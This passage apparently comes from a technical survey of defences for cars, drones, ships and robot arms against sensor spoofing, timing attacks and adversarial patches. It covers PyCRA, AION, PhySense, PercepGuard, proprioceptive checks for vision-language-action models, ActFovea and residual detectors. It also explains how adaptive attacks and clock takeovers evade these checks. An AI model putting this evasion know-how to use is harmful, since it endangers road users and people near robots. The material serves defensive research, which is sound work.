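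A variant takes samples in pairs, half a resonant cycle apart (152 microseconds at 3,280 Hz). The tone reverses between the two samples while the true acceleration barely changes, so averaging them removes all but about 1% of the tone, without the long wait. However, the spacing suits only one frequency. One of the tested models resonated anywhere from 2.5 to 6.3 kHz, and the 152-microsecond spacing would let through 73% of a 5 kHz tone.

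Random delays also need adjusting for sensors with more than one resonant frequency. Trippel and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of one divided by the least common multiple of the resonant frequencies. This appears to be a mistake, because for 3,000 and 5,000 Hz it gives 67 microseconds, a fraction of a cycle of either tone. Using the greatest common divisor instead gives 1 millisecond, which contains whole cycles of both.

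In a test on two accelerometers, both methods weakened the false square wave that an attacker tried to produce. The sensors lay still, so the test did not measure how much real motion the averaging would remove.

Both methods output a corrected reading and raise no alarm, although a sudden rise in scatter could serve as one. Neither helps once the amplifier clips, because the false offset is then present at every instant. They also do little against an attacker who only wants to cause noise. Trippel and colleagues made a fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes by playing a plain tone that was not tuned to the sampling rate.

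### Switching the sensor's own signal off

Active sensors, such as LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic parking sensors, emit a signal and measure what comes back. Software can test them by briefly switching off the emitter. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) develop this idea under the name PyCRA in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*.

The software switches the emitter off at moments the attacker cannot predict and checks the receiver's samples. With no emitted signal to reflect, the received signal should drop to background noise within the sensor's normal settling time. If it does not, something else is transmitting, and the software raises an alarm.

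The controller loses one measurement with each silence. If a sensor takes 1,000 samples a second and the software silences a random 1% of them, the controller loses ten measurements a second, and the software detects a continuous false signal after a tenth of a second on average. More frequent silences let the software detect an attack sooner but leave the controller with less data, and long gaps can make the machine lose control.

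An attacker can avoid detection by noticing the silence and stopping in time. *Sampling Race* describes an attack with a reaction time of 2.8 microseconds. The original PyCRA design took 200,000 samples a second, or one every 5 microseconds, so the false signal could be gone before the next sample. The defender would have to sample more than 357,000 times a second to catch this attacker, and a faster attacker would require a higher rate.

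If a sensor varies the signal it emits, an attacker must copy that signal to fake an echo. Some newer LiDAR units put a recognisable pattern into their pulses or use unusual scanning patterns. An attacker who took 2.8 microseconds to read and copy each pulse would create an echo that seemed to come from at least 420 m away, beyond the range of most car LiDARs. Faster electronics would make the echo seem closer, and a repeating pattern would let the attacker prepare in advance.

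### Changing a camera's settings between frames

Software can check a camera's signal by varying the exposure time and seeing whether the picture changes as it should. Suppose a pixel has a raw value of 40 after a 5-millisecond exposure. At 10 milliseconds, the same scene should give about 80. If interference in the wiring adds 30 to both values, they become 70 and 110, a ratio of 1.57 instead of 2.

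This test needs pixel values from before the image processor adjusts their brightness, and it works only where the pixels are not saturated. Movement between frames also changes pixel values, so the software has to compare either large areas or parts of the scene that stay still. It must also override the camera's automatic exposure, which would otherwise counteract the change. The darker frames may make objects harder to detect.

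The test outputs an alarm or a map of suspect lines. It can expose signals that enter after the light sensor, but light from a printed patch, a projected image or a steady laser enters through the lens and scales with exposure just as light from the scene does. A rapidly flickering light is easier to detect because the stripes it leaves in the image change with the exposure time.

### Filtering and reconstructing the signal

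If engineers know a sensor's resonant frequency, they can calculate where a tone at that frequency would appear after sampling and filter it out. In the example above, a 3,280 Hz tone appears at 20 Hz. A filter at 20 Hz removes it, along with any real vibration at 20 Hz, and adds a small delay to the control loop.

The attacker can get past this filter by moving the tone to 3,300 Hz, where it produces a constant reading. Gravity and steady braking also produce constant readings, so a filter that removed the tone would remove them too. A second motion sensor with a different resonant frequency would help, since real motion affects both sensors and the tone mainly affects one.

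Software can also use PyCRA's silences to repair a signal. While the emitter is off, the receiver picks up only the attacker's signal, which the software can subtract from later readings. This works as long as the attacker's signal stays the same after the silence ends.

Software can replace a corrupted band of lines in a camera frame with the same lines from the previous frame. The repaired picture looks complete, but it can hide a pedestrian who has just stepped into that band. Marking the lines as missing is safer if the detector can handle gaps.

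### When the data are genuine but late

An attacker can also leave the sensor data intact and change when the data arrive or the recording time the software uses for them. Cars that combine camera images with LiDAR scans have to pair recordings from the same moment. ROS 2, a widely used messaging system for robots, can do this by matching each message to the one with the nearest timestamp, within a set tolerance.

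*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts et al., 2025) assumes that every message is authentic and unaltered and that the attacker can only delay messages. A delay alone mismatches the camera and LiDAR streams unless the messages are timestamped, in which case the attacker must also disturb the clocks. In tests on four traffic scenarios, all four fusion algorithms performed worse as the delay grew, and delaying the LiDAR did more harm than delaying the camera.

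In *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage their DejaVu attack can do with a single frame of delay. The scores below are mean average precision for cars, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections.

| Stream delayed by one frame | MVXNet | BEVFusion |
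|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | About the same as LiDAR alone | 9.6 |

*Detection scores from Shahriar and colleagues. The two models ran on different datasets.*

The last row suggests that much of the loss comes from old data, since two streams with the same delay still match. A frame in MVXNet's dataset lasts about a tenth of a second. In that time, a car with a relative speed of 50 km/h moves 1.4 m, enough to put a correctly detected car in the wrong place. Software could correct for most of this movement if it had the true delay, but false timestamps hide that delay.

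MVXNet combines its sensor data early, a design that Finkenzeller and colleagues had found more robust than the others, so the type of fusion is a poor predictor of how robust a system will be.

In a tracking test, delaying the camera stream alone by three frames cut the accuracy score for cars by 73%. Delaying both streams by five frames cut it by only 1.4%, although a real car would then be reacting to a scene half a second old.

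Shahriar and colleagues also ran the attack in a simulator with Autoware, so the car's response affected what it sensed next. A malicious program impersonated the LiDAR and sent old scans with new timestamps. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They reported no success rate for these demonstrations and did not use a real car.

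**Timestamp checks** use each message's timestamp, sequence number and arrival time. The software tests whether the times increase, whether their spacing fits the sensor's frame rate and whether the data are recent, then accepts or drops the message. This takes almost no computing time. It should work against the attack on Autoware, where the real LiDAR was still transmitting and the false scans added extra messages. Authenticating the sender would also have helped, because the attacker was impersonating a sensor.

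Checks that compare sensor timestamps fail if the attacker controls the clock that all the sensors follow. On a test network of four small computers, Shahriar and colleagues had one computer take over as the reference clock and repeatedly set the time back. The fusion software kept accepting pairs of sensor readings with matching timestamps, even though the readings came from different moments. The researchers recommend signed timestamps from hardware clocks and comparing several time sources, such as the network clock and satellite time.

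**Stream alignment** compares what the sensors recorded. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents AION, a detector that uses a small neural network to turn each camera image and each LiDAR scan into 256 numbers. In training, the network learns to give similar numbers to recordings from the same moment and less similar numbers to recordings further apart in time.

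AION keeps three recent samples from each sensor and calculates the similarity of every camera–LiDAR pair, which gives a 3 × 3 grid. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity. If the streams are aligned, the best path is the diagonal and its total is close to 3. A lower total gives a higher anomaly score.

The team tested seven timing attacks on recorded data from two public datasets. They report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that an attacked sequence scores higher than a normal one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the average was about 0.95 when the attack affected only one sensor.

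When both streams froze together, the figure fell to 0.13 on one dataset and 0.10 on the other. These values are far below chance because two frozen streams match better than two normal ones. A car waiting at a red light produces much the same pattern, so AION would need other evidence, such as wheel speed or IMU readings, to distinguish frozen streams from a stationary car. Reversing the order of frames in both streams gave about 0.5.

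A second detector, in the DejaVu paper, learns what normal similarity grids look like and flags unusual ones. It scored 0.97 and 0.99 against constant attacks on both sensors, and 0.92 and 0.88 against random ones. But the paper's constant attack made the two streams less similar, so the result does not show that the detector would detect a joint freeze.

AION takes 3.26 milliseconds per frame on an older graphics card, about 3% to 7% of the time available at 10 to 20 frames a second. False alarms could be a bigger problem. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 360 false alarms an hour. The researchers did not connect AION to a driving system, so its effect on a moving car is unknown.

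Ordinary network jitter causes some misalignment, so engineers also have to decide how much to allow. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible measure of misalignment, which gave better estimates of how much a camera–LiDAR system could tolerate. These estimates could help engineers set the limit, though a careful attacker could still stay just inside it.

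### Which checks a software update can add

| Defence | Access the software needs | Where an update is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Random or paired sampling | Control over when the converter samples | Analogue sensors connected to a programmable converter |
| Switching off the emitter | Fast control of the emitter, and raw receiver samples | Simple active sensors that the machine's own controller operates |
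| Varying the exposure | Exposure control for each frame, and raw pixel values | Cameras whose drivers provide both |
| Filtering | Samples at the full rate, and the resonant frequency | Most motion sensors, except where aliasing has hidden the tone |
| Timestamp checks | Message times, counters and arrival times | Almost any machine |
| Stream alignment | Intermediate results from the perception model | Machines whose owner or maker controls that model |

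Software can randomise sampling only if it controls when the sensor's signal is sampled. Of the 20 accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues tested, 17 are digital, with the converter inside the chip, so software receives digitised readings and cannot choose when the chip samples. Fifteen of the 20 models were vulnerable to the aliasing attack, but only two of those were analogue, and the researchers tested their defences on those two. For the other 13, the chip maker would have to add random sampling to the sensor itself.

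LiDAR buyers also depend on the manufacturer, which decides the pulse pattern and often supplies units that deliver only processed distances. Signed timestamps require the manufacturer's help too if the sensor has no secure clock or key. A carmaker can add timestamp checks and stream alignment on its own, but those cannot detect a false signal that arrives on time and agrees with the other sensors.

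## Checking whether perception is consistent with the physical world

A printed patch passes the checks at the sensor interface because the camera records it correctly and on time. Engineers can next try to stop it at the perception model by hardening the model, cleaning its input, or testing whether its output is physically plausible.

### What hardening and cleaning achieve

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared defences of the first two kinds on two driving tasks: detecting stop signs with YOLOv8, and estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead with the neural network from OpenPilot, a commercially available driver-assistance system. For the distance task, the researchers altered the pixels on the lead vehicle in recorded videos and measured the error in the estimate.

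The strongest attack, Auto-PGD, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction increases the model's error. It made vehicles within 20 m seem 34 m further away on average.

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
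| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

*Average errors under Auto-PGD, from Chen and colleagues. A negative error means that the vehicle seems too close.*

Three of the defences cut the error at close range to 5 or 6 m, but each has a drawback. Random resizing made distant vehicles seem more than 20 m too close under every attack, including random noise, which had hardly affected the undefended network. A car with this defence might brake for traffic that is still far away. Diffusion cleaning uses an image generator to reconstruct a plausible clean picture, and a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 to 60 m while it waits for the result.

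Adversarial training adds no delay, but it may protect only against the attacks in the training data. When the team trained the stop-sign detector on RP2 stickers, its accuracy score under a simpler attack fell from 73 to 41 out of 100. Training on a mixture of attacks raised the score to 89. On the distance task, the network trained on a mixture made one very large error, −43 m at long range under random noise. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off for better performance at close range. However, the same network was off by less than 1.5 m at long range under the other three attacks, so the result may be an anomaly.

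The tests of the retrained models also used stored attack images rather than new ones computed against those models, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving planners, tried changing the image's colours, smoothing it and adding noise. The attack still succeeded every time on every planner with each of these defences.

### PercepGuard: does the track fit the label?

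Checking a model's output doesn't require changing the image or the model. PercepGuard, an attack detector for self-driving cars, uses the boxes that the tracker links from frame to frame. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of the earlier steps, predicts an object's class from the shape and movement of its boxes. Information about the car's own motion helps with this prediction, because even a parked van's box grows as the car approaches. If the predicted class differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a patch on the back of a van may make the object detector label it "person", but the van's box is still wide and moves like a vehicle's.

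Yu and colleagues compared PercepGuard with their own system, PhySense, using PercepGuard's published code and settings. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the mislabelled objects but also raised an alarm for 23% of the correctly labelled ones. If errors on different objects were independent, a scene with ten correctly labelled objects would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. Yu and colleagues say this happened because the patches changed the boxes as well as the labels, and because the attacks made the detector lose some objects for a few frames. When such an object reappeared, it seemed to have jumped, so a cyclist could appear to move as fast as a car.

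### PhySense: size, texture, behaviour and interactions

PhySense uses several kinds of physical evidence, so that a patch which distorts one of them does not decide the result. It first converts each flat detection into a three-dimensional box. A second neural network estimates the box's eight corners from the camera image, and their average gives the object's position *c*. The software then calculates speed and acceleration along the ground from successive positions. With *r* frames a second, the acceleration is

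$$a(t)=r^2\big[c(t)-2c(t-1/r)+c(t-2/r)\big]$$

Calculating acceleration from positions magnifies small errors. The team's simulated videos run at 5 frames a second, and at that rate independent errors of 5 cm in each position produce an acceleration error of about 3 m/s², as much as gentle braking. PhySense ignores vertical motion because it is usually small compared with the measurement noise.

**Appearance** covers size and surface texture. For size, PhySense uses driving datasets to find how often each class of object has a given length, width and height, then applies Bayes' rule to turn those frequencies into class probabilities. For texture, it samples eight small regions of the object and counts the patterns of lighter and darker pixels in each. A set of decision trees then estimates whether the surface looks more like, for example, a car or a pedestrian's clothing.

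**Behaviour** is what the object does over time, such as turning left. A recurrent network recognises it from the object's recent positions, speeds, accelerations and sizes. Three people labelled 13,857 examples to train this network, because existing datasets had few behaviour labels. Simple rules then remove the network's impossible answers, such as "turning" for an object moving in a constant direction.

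**Interactions** with other road users provide evidence of what an object is. If a detector mislabels a car as a pedestrian, the driver behind it will still keep a normal following distance. PhySense treats two objects as interacting if they would reach the same point at nearly the same time, or if the zones of collision risk around them overlap. It then uses rules to classify the interaction as one of 25 types, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

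PhySense combines all this in a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels connected items together instead of one at a time. Each object is a node in a graph, and a line joins each pair of interacting objects. For any proposed set of labels *y*, the model calculates a total score:

$$E=\sum_k\Big[\sum_f p(y_k\mid f)+w_1(y_k)\sum_{b\in B(y_k)}p_b(k)+\sum_{j\in N(k)}w_2(y_k,y_j)\Big]$$

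The first term adds the probabilities of label *y*<sub>k</sub> given each appearance feature *f*. The second adds the probabilities of the behaviours *B* that belong to that label, and the third covers the objects *N*(*k*) that interact with object *k*. The model learns the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> from labelled scenes, and they set how much each kind of evidence counts for each class. PhySense chooses the labels with the highest total and raises an alarm for any object whose label differs from the detector's.

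Suppose that size, texture, behaviour and interactions contribute 0.90, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.50 to the score for "car", and 0.01, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to the score for "pedestrian". The totals are 2.75 for car and 0.51 for pedestrian. If a patch changes the texture contributions to 0.05 for car and 0.80 for pedestrian, car still has the higher total, 2.25 to 1.01.

The graph also extends over time. PhySense matches objects to those in the previous frame, and if its earlier label agreed with the detector's, it reuses that label. It can then spend most of its computing time on new or suspicious objects.

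### Making PhySense fast enough

In the first version, the main steps ran one after another and took about 70 milliseconds in total. Texture analysis took more than half of that. The team divided this work among several processor threads, choosing the number of threads based on how many objects were in the previous frame. They also arranged the steps as a pipeline, so one stage could start a new frame while the next finished the old one. The average time fell to 37 milliseconds per frame, or about 27 frames a second.

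That speed required a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card and processor, and a small onboard computer would be slower. Sampling one texture region instead of eight would save time, but PhySense would then correct 95.2% of labels instead of 98.3%. In a driving simulator, the extra delay moved the car's path by less than 3 cm on average, but this test measured only how well the car followed a set route.

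### How well PhySense works

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on videos from the CARLA simulator. They used printed-patch and projected-light attacks on five classes of road user and kept only the cases where the attack changed a correct label to a wrong one.

PhySense detected between 99.65% and 100% of these errors. It supplied the right label for about 98% to 99% of them on nuScenes and CARLA, and for nearly all on KITTI. Two image-cleaning methods did much worse: Jujutsu restored the right label in only 11% of cases and DiffPure in 25%. DiffPure changed the label of nearly every attacked image, but often to another wrong one. It was trained on smaller images and sometimes added extra wheels to vehicles.

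On nuScenes, PhySense's reported rate of wrong labels for attacked objects is over 5%, which is hard to reconcile with it reportedly correcting more than 98% of them.

False alarms are a more practical concern. PhySense flagged about 5% of correct labels on nuScenes and CARLA and none on KITTI. At 5%, a scene with ten objects has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Most of these errors confused cars with trucks, which a self-driving car usually treats alike. Designers could therefore ignore car–truck mismatches and raise an alarm only for cases such as a car labelled as a pedestrian.

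For the road tests, the team drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and ran PhySense on the recorded videos. They put printed patches, screens and projected patterns on two target vehicles. The screens and projections often failed in daylight, so the team tested them after dark or in garages. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view. PhySense did not control the Tesla, so the tests do not show how a car would respond to its alarms.

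PhySense also checks only the objects the detector reports. If a patch hides a stop sign completely, PhySense has no label to compare with the evidence.

### Adaptive attacks on PhySense

The team tested three attacks that took PhySense into account. The first targeted its texture and behaviour analysis, and 12% of the altered inputs got past it at least once. The second used the final outputs of the detector and PhySense as a guide, and 7% succeeded. The third targeted the reuse of old labels and never worked. Most attempts failed because the detector and PhySense did not keep making the same mistake.

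These rates may understate the danger. Parts of PhySense have no usable gradient, so the attacks relied on a slow trial-and-error search, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more time could do better. The first attack also left out size, the most valuable evidence. PhySense corrected only 70% of labels without size, compared with 83% without behaviour and 87% without texture. The size estimate comes from a neural network that analyses the same camera image as the detector, so an attacker might be able to mislead both.

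### When the attacker can shape the evidence

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) examined that problem in drones that use a camera to follow a person. Their attack makes the drone fly dangerously close to its target. It worked in every flight of a drone the team had built, whose tracking model they knew in full, and it also affected three commercial drones. They report that an adaptive form of the attack can bypass current consistency checks, including PercepGuard and PhySense.

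The drone was following a person, so the label was correct and a check for wrong labels could not detect the error, which was in the apparent distance. PercepGuard and PhySense also take their evidence from the attacked image. PercepGuard uses the shape and movement of the bounding box, and PhySense uses size, texture and behaviour. An attacker who controls enough of what the camera records can make that evidence agree with the false result.

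How well a check works therefore depends on how independent its evidence is. Adding more features from one camera, as PhySense does, forces the attacker to satisfy more conditions at once, but a strong enough attacker may satisfy them all. A measurement that the altered object does not affect is harder to evade.

### Agreement between sensors

Ships can often check camera detections against radar, which measures an object's position and movement independently. Many vessels also broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes a system that combines these sources for people who supervise ships remotely. The system compares the sources and gives each detected object a confidence score that accounts for possible attacks. If a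 vessel appears in the camera data but not in the radar or AIS data, the score can fall even when the image model's confidence is high.

The team tested the method in sea trials and compared it with single-sensor models and existing defences. It reduced the loss, a measure of error, by up to 100% for adversarial patches and for false signals, but by at most 35% for attacks that combined several techniques. These are the best results for each kind of attack, so typical reductions may be smaller.

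The weaker result against combined attacks fits what Walter and colleagues found when they attacked a basic fusion system. They could still mislead it by placing false AIS messages where both camera and radar detected a small real object, such as a buoy. All three sources then indicated an object, but the system misidentified it. They therefore added further defences beyond fusion.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies PercepGuard's idea to ports that need to recognise hostile uncrewed boats. PercepGuard measures motion with the same camera that supplies the label, so one attack can corrupt both. Reifschneider's design instead compares the camera's label with the boat's speed and rate of approach, measured by radar. Repainting a boat does not change its radar track, so the attacker would have to make the boat move like the vessel it imitates.

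Reifschneider first tested adversarial patches on the camera model. The patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. A simple rule catches the hidden boats by raising an alarm when the radar has a track and the camera has no matching detection. The rule misses a boat disguised as a fishing vessel, because the camera still detects it.

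The check on approach rate flagged 94% to 95% of boats that were labelled as recreational and headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged 12% of them. Using both checks produced false alarms for 4.9% of ordinary vessels and 12.3% of recreational ones. If 50 recreational boats passed a port in an afternoon, it would get about six false alarms.

A boat that stays below both limits raises no alarm, but from 6 nautical miles away it needs at least 31 minutes to arrive. The check gives the defender time even when it detects nothing, although on some approaches the warning time falls to about a minute. The tests used recorded AIS tracks in place of radar and added simulated attacks to them. Real radar tracks are noisier, and software must also match each one to the right boat in the camera image.

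Different sensors do not always give independent evidence. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a single physical object that misled camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. All three measure the object's surface, so changing its shape can affect them all. Radar works well in Reifschneider's check because it measures the boat's movement, which a disguise does not change.

### Robots without an object list

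PercepGuard and PhySense need labels and tracks to check, and the vision-language-action models in some robot arms may provide neither. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models usually have a vision network that converts the image into numerical features, a language model that combines these with the user's instruction, and a final part that produces commands for the arm. Many of these models output an "action chunk", several movements planned from one observation, so a single bad image can affect all of them.

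End-to-end driving systems have the same gap, which Sahu and colleagues' AD² detector addresses by comparing camera images with one another. A robot arm also has evidence from its joint sensors, which measure the arm's position (proprioception). A patch on the table cannot change those measurements.

### Comparing the camera image with the joint sensors

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) studied patches that work on many tasks, including tasks the attacker has never seen. They found that these patches disturb the model's features for the robot itself. Some create features that resemble a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one.

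The defence calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It uses the joint angles, the manufacturer's 3D model of the wrist and gripper, and the camera's known position to project points on the arm's surface into the image. The vision network already divides the image into a grid of cells, so the result is a list of cells that should contain the arm.

The defence then estimates where the arm is according to the network's features. From 1,000 normal images for each group of tasks, it has learned the typical features of robot cells and of background cells, and how much both vary. It scores each new cell by how much better its features fit the robot than the background, and converts the scores into shares *π*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1. If *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from cell *k* to the nearest cell that should contain the arm, the mismatch is

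$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k d_k^2}$$

When all the robot-like features are in the right place, *D* is zero. If 10% of the total share moves to a patch ten cells away, *D* rises to about 3.2 cells. An alarm sounds when *D* exceeds a limit. Wang, Xu and Li set this limit using images with harmless patches of random noise, so they needed no examples of real attacks.

After an alarm, the software finds the cells that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the vision network. It hides more cells until *D* falls below the limit or it has hidden the maximum number allowed. It never hides the cells where the arm should be, so a patch stuck to the arm would probably remain in the network's input.

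The team tested two widely used models, OpenVLA and π₀, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. One of the attacks below, VLA-Hijack, is a patch that suppresses the arm's features. The other, a "phantom" attack, places a second robot arm in view.

| Model and attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 68% | 2% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | 68% | 4% | 60% |
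| π₀, VLA-Hijack | 92% | 21% | 89% |
| π₀, phantom arm | 92% | 45% | 83% |

*Share of tasks completed, averaged over four groups of tasks, from Wang, Xu and Li.*

The joint sensors helped most against the phantom arm. It looks entirely natural, so the five image-only detectors in the comparison performed poorly. On OpenVLA, four of them scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on the measure used for AION, where 0.5 is chance. The fifth scored 0.78, and the joint check scored 0.97. Against ordinary patches, the joint check's advantage was smaller, and on π₀ one image-only method did slightly better, perhaps because those patches looked so unusual.

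The defence raised false alarms on an average of 1.7% of normal images for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π₀. At 1.7%, a task with 200 checks would produce three or four false alarms. These do little harm, because the defence only hides a few cells and the robot carries on. When the defence was running and there was no attack, success rates stayed within three percentage points of their usual values.

The team also tested a real robot arm on putting a yellow toy duck into a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a patch in view. With the defence running, the software detected the patch in all 20 attempts and the arm succeeded in 16. The test was small, with only one task and one patch, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

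In simulation, changing the lighting or background had little effect on how well the check separated attacked images from normal ones, but moving the camera had a larger effect. After the camera turned 5 degrees, the arm's calculated position no longer matched the image, and the check usually detected the mismatch. This is useful for finding a camera that someone has knocked, but hiding cells would be the wrong response because the camera needs recalibrating.

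Wang, Xu and Li designed two adaptive attacks. One tried to leave the arm's features unchanged, and the other tried to keep *D* low while still misleading the robot. In both, the patches that avoided the defence did little more harm than random noise. They tested these attacks on only one model, one group of tasks and one type of patch, so other attacks might do better.

A more basic limit is that the check covers only the arm. A patch that makes the robot mistake one object for another can leave the arm's features intact, so the robot would pick up the wrong object without triggering an alarm. Wang, Xu and Li expect such attacks to require more knowledge of the task. The check also depends on accurate joint readings, which malware inside the robot could change.

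### ActFovea: comparing images with actions

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds time and movement to the comparison. Its software uses the joint positions and the latest commands to predict where the gripper should be in the image and how it should move. It then checks whether the picture changes as predicted and whether the images are recent. If the arm has moved 5 cm and the picture has not changed, the image is probably old.

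ActFovea uses the pattern of disagreement to decide what has gone wrong. If an image is late, it shifts the image to match the arm's current position, and if an area looks suspicious, it tries to reconstruct that area. It then runs the robot's model on the original and repaired images and compares the direction, size and smoothness of the planned movements. Depending on the result, the robot carries out the whole action chunk, only the first part of it, or a slower version.

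The team tested π₀ on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts at each task in every condition.

| Disturbance | Undisturbed | Disturbed, no defence | Disturbed, with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern laid over part of the image | 93.0% | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images three frames late | 92.6% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Gradual drift in the planned movements | 92.7% | 83.1% | 90.1% |

*Share of tasks completed, from Yu, Wang and colleagues.*

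With ActFovea running and no disturbance, the success rate was between 93.0% and 93.8%, so the defence did not interfere with normal operation. However, the paper reports no false-alarm rate and includes no tests on a real robot or against an attacker who knows the defence. The overlays were fixed checked patterns, not designed to mislead the model.

The large improvement against overlays also depends on their being partly transparent. If *P* is the observed area, *Q* the estimated pattern and *α* its opacity, ActFovea reconstructs the original as

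$$\hat{X}=\frac{P-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

At an opacity of 0.5 this doubles any error in *P*, and at 0.9 it multiplies the error by ten. A printed patch is opaque (*α* = 1), so the image contains no information about the scene behind it and the formula fails. ActFovea also needs a clean image from before the pattern appeared, which it would not have if the patch was there from the start.

Removing parts of ActFovea showed that an incomplete defence can be worse than none. Without the set of repaired images, the robot completed only 16% of tasks under the overlay, compared with 49.3% with no defence. A fixed rule that always smoothed and limited the robot's movements cut success to 82% even when nothing was wrong.

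In a final test, the robot kept receiving the same old image while its arm moved. AION had missed a simultaneous freeze of camera and LiDAR, but ActFovea can compare the frozen image with the moving joints. ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 attempts, after an average of two more small movements. With the stopping function disabled, the robot made about 259 more movements after the software detected the problem. ActFovea completed none of these tasks because it had no current image to work from, and Yu, Wang and colleagues do not guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision as it stops.

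## Comparing measurements with a model of the machine

ActFovea uses a robot's latest commands to predict where its gripper should appear in the image. Control engineers have long used the same idea without a camera. A controller can use a model of the machine and the commands it has sent to the motors, valves or rotors to calculate what the sensors should read next. If the readings differ from the prediction by a lot, or by a little for a long time, something may be wrong.

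### The estimator and its residual

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the standard linear model:

$$x(t+1)=F\,x(t)+G\,u(t)+v(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,x(t)+n(t)$$

The state *x* lists the quantities that describe the machine, such as its position and speed. The commands are *u* and the sensor readings are *y*. The matrix *F* describes how the state changes by itself, *G* describes how the commands change it, and *C* describes which parts of it the sensors measure. The term *v* represents disturbances such as wind, and *n* represents sensor noise.

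In a water tank, the state is the water level. If no water flows, the level stays the same, so *F* is 1. If the tank's base is 1.5 m² and water flows in at 3 litres a second, the level rises by 2 mm in each one-second step.

The software cannot observe the true state, so it keeps an estimate and corrects it with every reading:

$$\hat{x}(t+1)=F\,\hat{x}(t)+G\,u(t)+L\,r(t),\qquad r(t)=y(t)-C\,\hat{x}(t)$$

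The residual *r* is the reading minus the predicted reading, and the gain *L* sets how far each residual moves the estimate. When a sensor measures a single quantity directly, a gain of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway to the reading. A Kalman filter uses the gain that minimizes the expected squared error, given the usual disturbances and noise. In normal operation, the residual averages zero and varies by a known amount.

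### Testing one residual or adding them up

The chi-squared test compares each residual with its usual variation:

$$z(t)=r(t)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r(t)$$

The covariance matrix *Σ* describes how much the residuals normally vary and how they vary together. With one sensor, *z* is the squared residual divided by its usual variance, so a residual of three standard deviations gives *z* = 9. An alarm sounds when *z* exceeds a threshold. For two sensors with Gaussian noise, a threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, so a machine that checks many times a second needs a much higher one.

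This test ignores history, and a small error can pass it indefinitely. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up the residuals instead:

$$S(t+1)=\max\big(0,\;S(t)+|r(t)|-b\big)$$

An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold, and *S* then returns to zero. The allowance *b* must exceed the average size of the residual in normal operation, or *S* would keep rising without an attack. Suppose *b* is 0.05 m and the threshold is 0.3 m. A steady residual of 0.08 m adds 0.03 m at each step and causes an alarm at the eleventh step. A single residual of 0.2 m adds 0.15 m, which disappears over the next few normal readings.

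In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compared a single-step test with a cumulative one at a room-sized water treatment plant, setting both to a false-alarm probability of 1%. Both tests caught a false acidity reading. In a second attack, an acid pump reported that it was off but kept running after the controller had ordered it to stop. Only the cumulative test caught this attack, which left the water's acidity inconsistent with the controller's commands. Residuals can therefore expose a false actuator as well as a false sensor.

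### Where the model comes from

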